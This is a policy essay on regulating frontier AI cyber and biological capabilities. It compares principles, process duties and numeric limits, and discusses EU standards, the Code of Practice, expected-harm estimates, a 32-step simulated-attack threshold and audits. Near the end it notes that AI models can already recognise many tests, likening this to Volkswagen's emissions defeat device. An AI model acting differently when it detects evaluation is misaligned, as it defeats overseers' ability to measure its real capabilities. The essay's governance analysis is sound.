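- A process duty: "Before releasing a model, a developer must test how much it can assist cyberattacks, record the methods and results, and justify the release in writing."
- A numeric limit: "A developer may not offer a model to the public if it completes the official simulated attack in any of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens."

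Suppose a model fails all ten official runs but succeeds in three of ten when the developer's own staff allow it 300 million tokens. The numeric limit permits the release. The process duty requires the developer to record the longer runs and explain why it is releasing the model anyway. Under the principle, nobody knows whether the release is lawful until a regulator or court decides what "acceptably" means, which may well happen only after an attack.

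| Form | What the text settles | Who exercises judgement | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Only the goal | The developer, then a regulator or court | Slowly, because the meaning of "acceptable" can change without an amendment |
| Process duty | The steps and the records | The developer, then whoever reviews its reasons | Fairly slowly, unless the text names particular tests |
| Numeric limit | The result that blocks a release | The drafters, in advance | Quickly, as models improve and attackers can afford longer runs |

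Setting the numeric limit also takes a lot of judgement, because the drafters must choose the simulated network, the number of runs and the token budget. Their choices bind everyone until somebody amends the text.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare precise rules to a 70-mile-an-hour speed limit and broad principles to an order to drive at a reasonable speed. The limit is easier to obey and enforce, but it is too strict on an empty road and too lax in fog. They would make a requirement more precise where people understand the risk well and know what reduces it, and where companies have reasons to interpret vague wording in their own favour. Whoever fills in the details should have the knowledge to do so, be able to update the text quickly and share the public's interest.

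In 2024 they considered testing for dangerous capabilities "more art than science", so they recommended keeping the duty to test abstract in statutes, regulations and even voluntary standards, while regulators and outside experts closely watched how developers carried it out. They recommended much more specific rules on what developers must report, because officials already know what to ask for and companies may prefer to keep that information private.

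Schuett and colleagues expect the rules to become more precise as knowledge improves, though this doesn't always happen. US nuclear regulators started with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island.

Part of their argument has weakened for hacking since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute has run the same simulated attacks on several companies' models, so officials now have at least one repeatable measurement that they could write into a rule, though they still have nothing comparable for biology.

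### From a Commission request to a European standard

The EU relies on harmonised standards to turn the AI Act's broad requirements into technical detail. The European Commission starts the process by sending a request that lists the legal requirements a standard must cover. It sent its AI request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts from companies, universities and campaign groups can join through their national body. The Commission says its officials attend meetings to check that the drafts fit the law, but do not write them.

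A draft then goes to a public enquiry, where national bodies vote and others can comment. The committee revises the text, the national bodies normally hold a final vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then reviews it. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. Companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to comply only after that reference is published.

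CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards by April 2025. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, blames the delay on the complexity of the work, a tight timetable, the organisations' limited resources and the need for an unusually large committee to agree. Some of the Act's requirements also had no equivalent in existing international work. For example, an existing international standard for managing AI within a company had different aims and definitions from the Act, so the Commission asked for a new one.

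CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the two organisations took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make standards available by the end of 2026. If a draft passed the public enquiry, the national bodies could skip the final vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next edition. This saves time, but a mistake pointed out during the enquiry could remain in a standard with legal force until that edition appears.

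Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were still not ready in the summer of 2026. The Commission announced the first reference to a harmonised standard in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems.

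None of this work covers general-purpose models. The Commission's request lists ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, all of which concern AI systems or their providers. As of May 2026, the Commission described the standards under development as being for high-risk systems.

The first standard took 41 months to reach the Official Journal after the Commission requested it. The Commission made that request two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. If the Commission requested a standard on dangerous capabilities in January 2027 and it took as long, it would arrive in June 2030. By then, any test the committee chose at the start would almost certainly be too easy.

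The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. The AI Standards Hub says that getting a clear picture used to require access to committee meetings or piecing together fragments of minutes and draft work programmes. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, concerned the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more open. Openness matters more for a harmonised standard than for most technical documents, because the people who write it in effect decide what counts as obeying the law.

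### The Code of Practice as a standard

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models took a little over nine months from its opening meeting in September 2024 to publication in July 2025. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments could comment on three drafts. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The Code came out ten weeks late but took much less time than the standards, because the chairs could settle the text themselves without a vote of national bodies. However, it has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard.

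The Code's Safety and Security chapter mostly sets procedures for developers to follow, but it also requires each developer to write its own limits. For each major risk, including cyberattacks, the developer normally divides models into tiers by capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the developer's model has reached. The developer describes the safeguards each tier would require and sets criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not release the model until it has reduced that risk.

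A developer might define these tiers for hacking:

| Tier | What the model can do | Planned safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain known attack methods | Ordinary refusals and monitoring |
| 2 | Complete a simulated attack on a company network | Identity checks for users who want hacking help |
| 3 | Break into a well-defended network without human help | No public access |

A test could verify each tier, but another developer could set the threshold for Tier 3 at a different level, or allow public access to a Tier 3 model with better filters. The Code requires both companies to explain their choices, but not to make the same ones. The AI Office can object, and the dispute is then over whether a particular company's reasons are good enough.

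The developer must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, along with its assumptions. Models have gone suddenly from failing hacking tests to passing them, so an exact date is unreliable. The forecast is still useful because a company that expects to reach Tier 3 in six months has no excuse for waiting until then to start work on the safeguards.

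The Code lets developers do less testing if a new model is at least as safe, for a particular risk, as one that already has an acceptable assessment. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on suitable benchmarks, and the developer must know of no change that would create new dangers or make existing ones worse. A company then doesn't have to repeat months of work for a smaller or cheaper version of the same model. But the comparison depends on the quality of the benchmarks, and is of little use once both models get every question right.

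Finally, the developer must decide who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines this part of the Code, which distinguishes overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the work is sound. In a large company, these jobs might go to a board committee, the executive in charge of the model, a risk officer and an internal auditor. The people doing them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code's wording leaves room for interpretation even on how to assign jobs inside a company, so the report, which appeared 15 months after the Code, clarifies it with a detailed checklist.

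### Thresholds that differ from company to company

Most leading developers had published capability thresholds for cyberattacks before the Code existed or soon after. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares them. Amazon's threshold applies to a model that would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks that use them. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, includes in its threshold a model that makes finding such flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert. Google's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". xAI had not set a threshold for cyberattacks and relied on its models to refuse harmful requests. Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had not set a threshold either.

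A model that made finding new flaws six times cheaper would fall short of Magic's numerical threshold but might well cross Amazon's, depending on who was using it. An outsider would have to estimate the harm to tell whether it crossed Google's.

Jackson and colleagues object that many of these thresholds are only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. They want numerical thresholds and suggest using Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain quantities affect one another. For phishing, such a network could link an AI model's writing ability to how many people open a false email, and then to how much money they lose. With new evidence about one link, the analyst can update the estimate of total risk. The paper does not propose a particular threshold.

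### Counting the expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does propose one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, start by translating the companies' wording into expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. They calculate this with and without the model, take the difference, and add up the differences for all types of attack.

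Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year on small companies, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm becomes $60 million, so the model adds $40 million. If the developer releases the model with strict identity checks that cut criminals' use of it by 90%, the added harm falls to $4 million.

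Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm if it were available to everyone through an API. A restricted release would have to reduce exposure to about 1/68, or 1.5%, of the public-access level to bring this below $1 billion.

These figures are very uncertain. The estimate starts from total cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose most of the other inputs themselves, and they left out the benefits of AI to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. They chose $1 billion because California's law uses that figure, but the law applies it to a single incident, while they apply it to a year's total.

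The conclusion about public access is more robust than the dollar figure. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the added harm is still about $14 billion. But nobody could check the forecast against actual losses later, because an extra $68 billion would be a 14% rise in a total that researchers cannot measure to within a factor of two.

### The proposed cyber threshold

Evaluators would test each model on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, using the same software and a budget of 100 million tokens for each run. If the model completed the whole attack in any run, its developer would have to apply stronger safeguards. This threshold does not depend on the dollar calculation, and companies could set stricter thresholds of their own.

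| Model | Released | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 |

No model from before 2026 had completed the attack, so the threshold marks a real change in ability. It also means nobody has to defend a figure such as 5% against someone who prefers 10%.

In April 2026 OpenAI decided that GPT-5.5 had reached the "High" threshold in its own rules, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's policy at the time had no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version had discussed the risk without setting an exact limit, and the company dropped the category in February. Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos Preview much more tightly than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5. But without a threshold, nobody could have held Anthropic to a written commitment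 if it had chosen to release the model to everyone.

The proposal has a statistical flaw. Anterola and colleagues don't want the result to depend on one lucky run, so their rule applies only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. With the method they name, this happens after a single success. One success in ten runs gives a lower limit of about 0.25%, which is enough to trigger the rule. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many runs the evaluators do. If p is the chance that a run succeeds and n is the number of runs, the chance of triggering the rule is

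1 − (1 − p)^n

| True success rate | Chance of triggering in 10 runs | Chance in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% |

A model that succeeds one time in 20 would probably pass with ten runs and fail with 30. The researchers want evaluators to fix the number of runs in advance so that a developer can't stop early after a good result. But whoever chooses that number is in effect setting the maximum acceptable success rate.

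The proposed threshold is also quickly becoming outdated. The success rate keeps rising with larger token budgets, and attackers will be able to afford more tokens as prices fall. By December 2026 the newest OpenAI models could also beat a much harder simulated network. Regulators can still use the 32-step attack to show that a model needs some safeguards, but not to determine which of the leading models need the strongest ones. Anterola and colleagues anticipate this and propose higher thresholds for finding new flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets. These would need harder tests.

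### Missing data for biology

The same method does not yet produce a threshold for biological weapons. An attacker would have to complete several stages, from planning to release, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Some stages depend mainly on information, which models can supply, while others depend on materials and laboratory skills that people learn by practice.

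Suppose, with invented figures, that a would-be attacker has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 1% chance of completing all the practical stages, which gives a 0.5% chance overall. A model that helped only with planning could at most double the overall chance, to 1%, whereas one that raised the practical chance to 20% would increase it twentyfold, to 10%. A useful threshold therefore has to be based on how much a model helps with the practical stages, which hardly any existing tests measure.

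Researchers can check some of their estimates for cyberattacks against breach reports and simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no comparable record exists, so those estimates have to come from experts imagining hypothetical attacks. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole process, leaves room for higher scores and is backed by several organisations. No one has published expert estimates for each stage that several companies accept.

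Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process. In these trials, Claude Opus 4 improved the experts' scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 1.97-fold, just under the company's warning level of twofold. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

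Companies' own thresholds are also hard to apply. Anthropic wrote of its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". Anterola and colleagues describe what a common threshold would require but say that nobody can apply it yet. A precise number would obscure the fact that it was based on guesses. Lawmakers can still require developers to test their models, state what remains unknown and apply safeguards when they cannot rule out serious help with such weapons.

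### What an auditor would examine

Somebody has to check that the developer meets a requirement, whichever form it takes. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of a company's software, computing hardware and decision-making. For the cyber requirement, auditors might rerun some of the developer's tests, inspect its training records and interview the staff who approved the release. They would look for theft of model weights and unintended behaviour as well as deliberate misuse. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive records on the company's premises.

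The four levels of confidence that Brundage and colleagues describe differ in how much the auditors take on trust:

| Level | What the auditors rely on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company, usually about one system | The best current practice; proposed as the minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More private records, fewer unsupported statements, and a view of the whole company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
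| 3 | Fewer assumptions and broader checks than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

They would combine occasional thorough audits with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and with automated monitoring of things that change daily. Level 1 is weak protection against a developer that wants to hide a bad result, because the auditors may never learn that the test took place.

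Auditors also need a standard to judge the company against. A financial auditor uses accounting standards that the client did not write, while an AI auditor has the developer's own framework, laws that mostly state goals, and good practice that is still developing. Under the numeric limit at the start of this section, the auditor could repeat the ten runs and report the result. Under the process duty, the auditor could confirm that the tests and records exist but would need an outside standard to judge whether the testing was thorough. Under the principle alone, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

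Some claims would be fairly easy to check. Suppose a developer says its identity checks stop at least 98.5% of criminals who apply for access to a model's hacking abilities. An auditor could submit 200 realistic false applications. If the developer rejected them all, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of similar applications get through. The test would not show that the share of criminals who gain access by any route is that low, because they can also steal a genuine customer's account or trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues list these as separate things to measure, but the figures an auditor would need may not be publicly available for all of them.

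Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. These measures would make audits more trustworthy but would not supply the missing criteria.

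### Who should write the limits

Developers have a financial interest in lenient standards. They also supply much of the expertise, write the frameworks that auditors check, and can afford to send staff to committee meetings for years. Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators should keep more of the work themselves where industry dominates a standards body.

The usual argument for relying on developers is that only they know enough. They employ many of the best specialists and have private information about how their models behave. The techniques that bring out one model's full abilities may not work on another, so each model's developer is often in the best position to find the ones that work on it. This is a good reason to let developers choose some of their methods and to give outside evaluators the developers' notes.

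Developers' technical expertise is a much weaker reason to let them decide how much danger is acceptable. An AI engineer may know how often a model can break into a simulated hospital network, but has no special authority to decide how much risk real hospitals should bear. People outside these companies can also test models. The AI Security Institute has used simulated attacks to detect large changes in the abilities of models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the 32-step threshold comes from researchers outside those companies.

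A developer that helps write a test learns how to pass it. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. AI models can already recognise many tests, even though no one intended them to. Evaluators should therefore publish the kind of task and the scoring rules, but keep some of the tasks secret and replace them regularly.

The slow European standards process is better suited to requirements that change little from one model to the next, such as those for record-keeping, incident reporting and access to weights. For limits on hacking ability, a public body with its own evaluators, such as the AI Office or the AI Security Institute, should be in charge and able to replace the test within weeks. Developers could propose better tests and apply stricter limits, but they should not be able to remove the common limit when their next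 model is about to exceed it.
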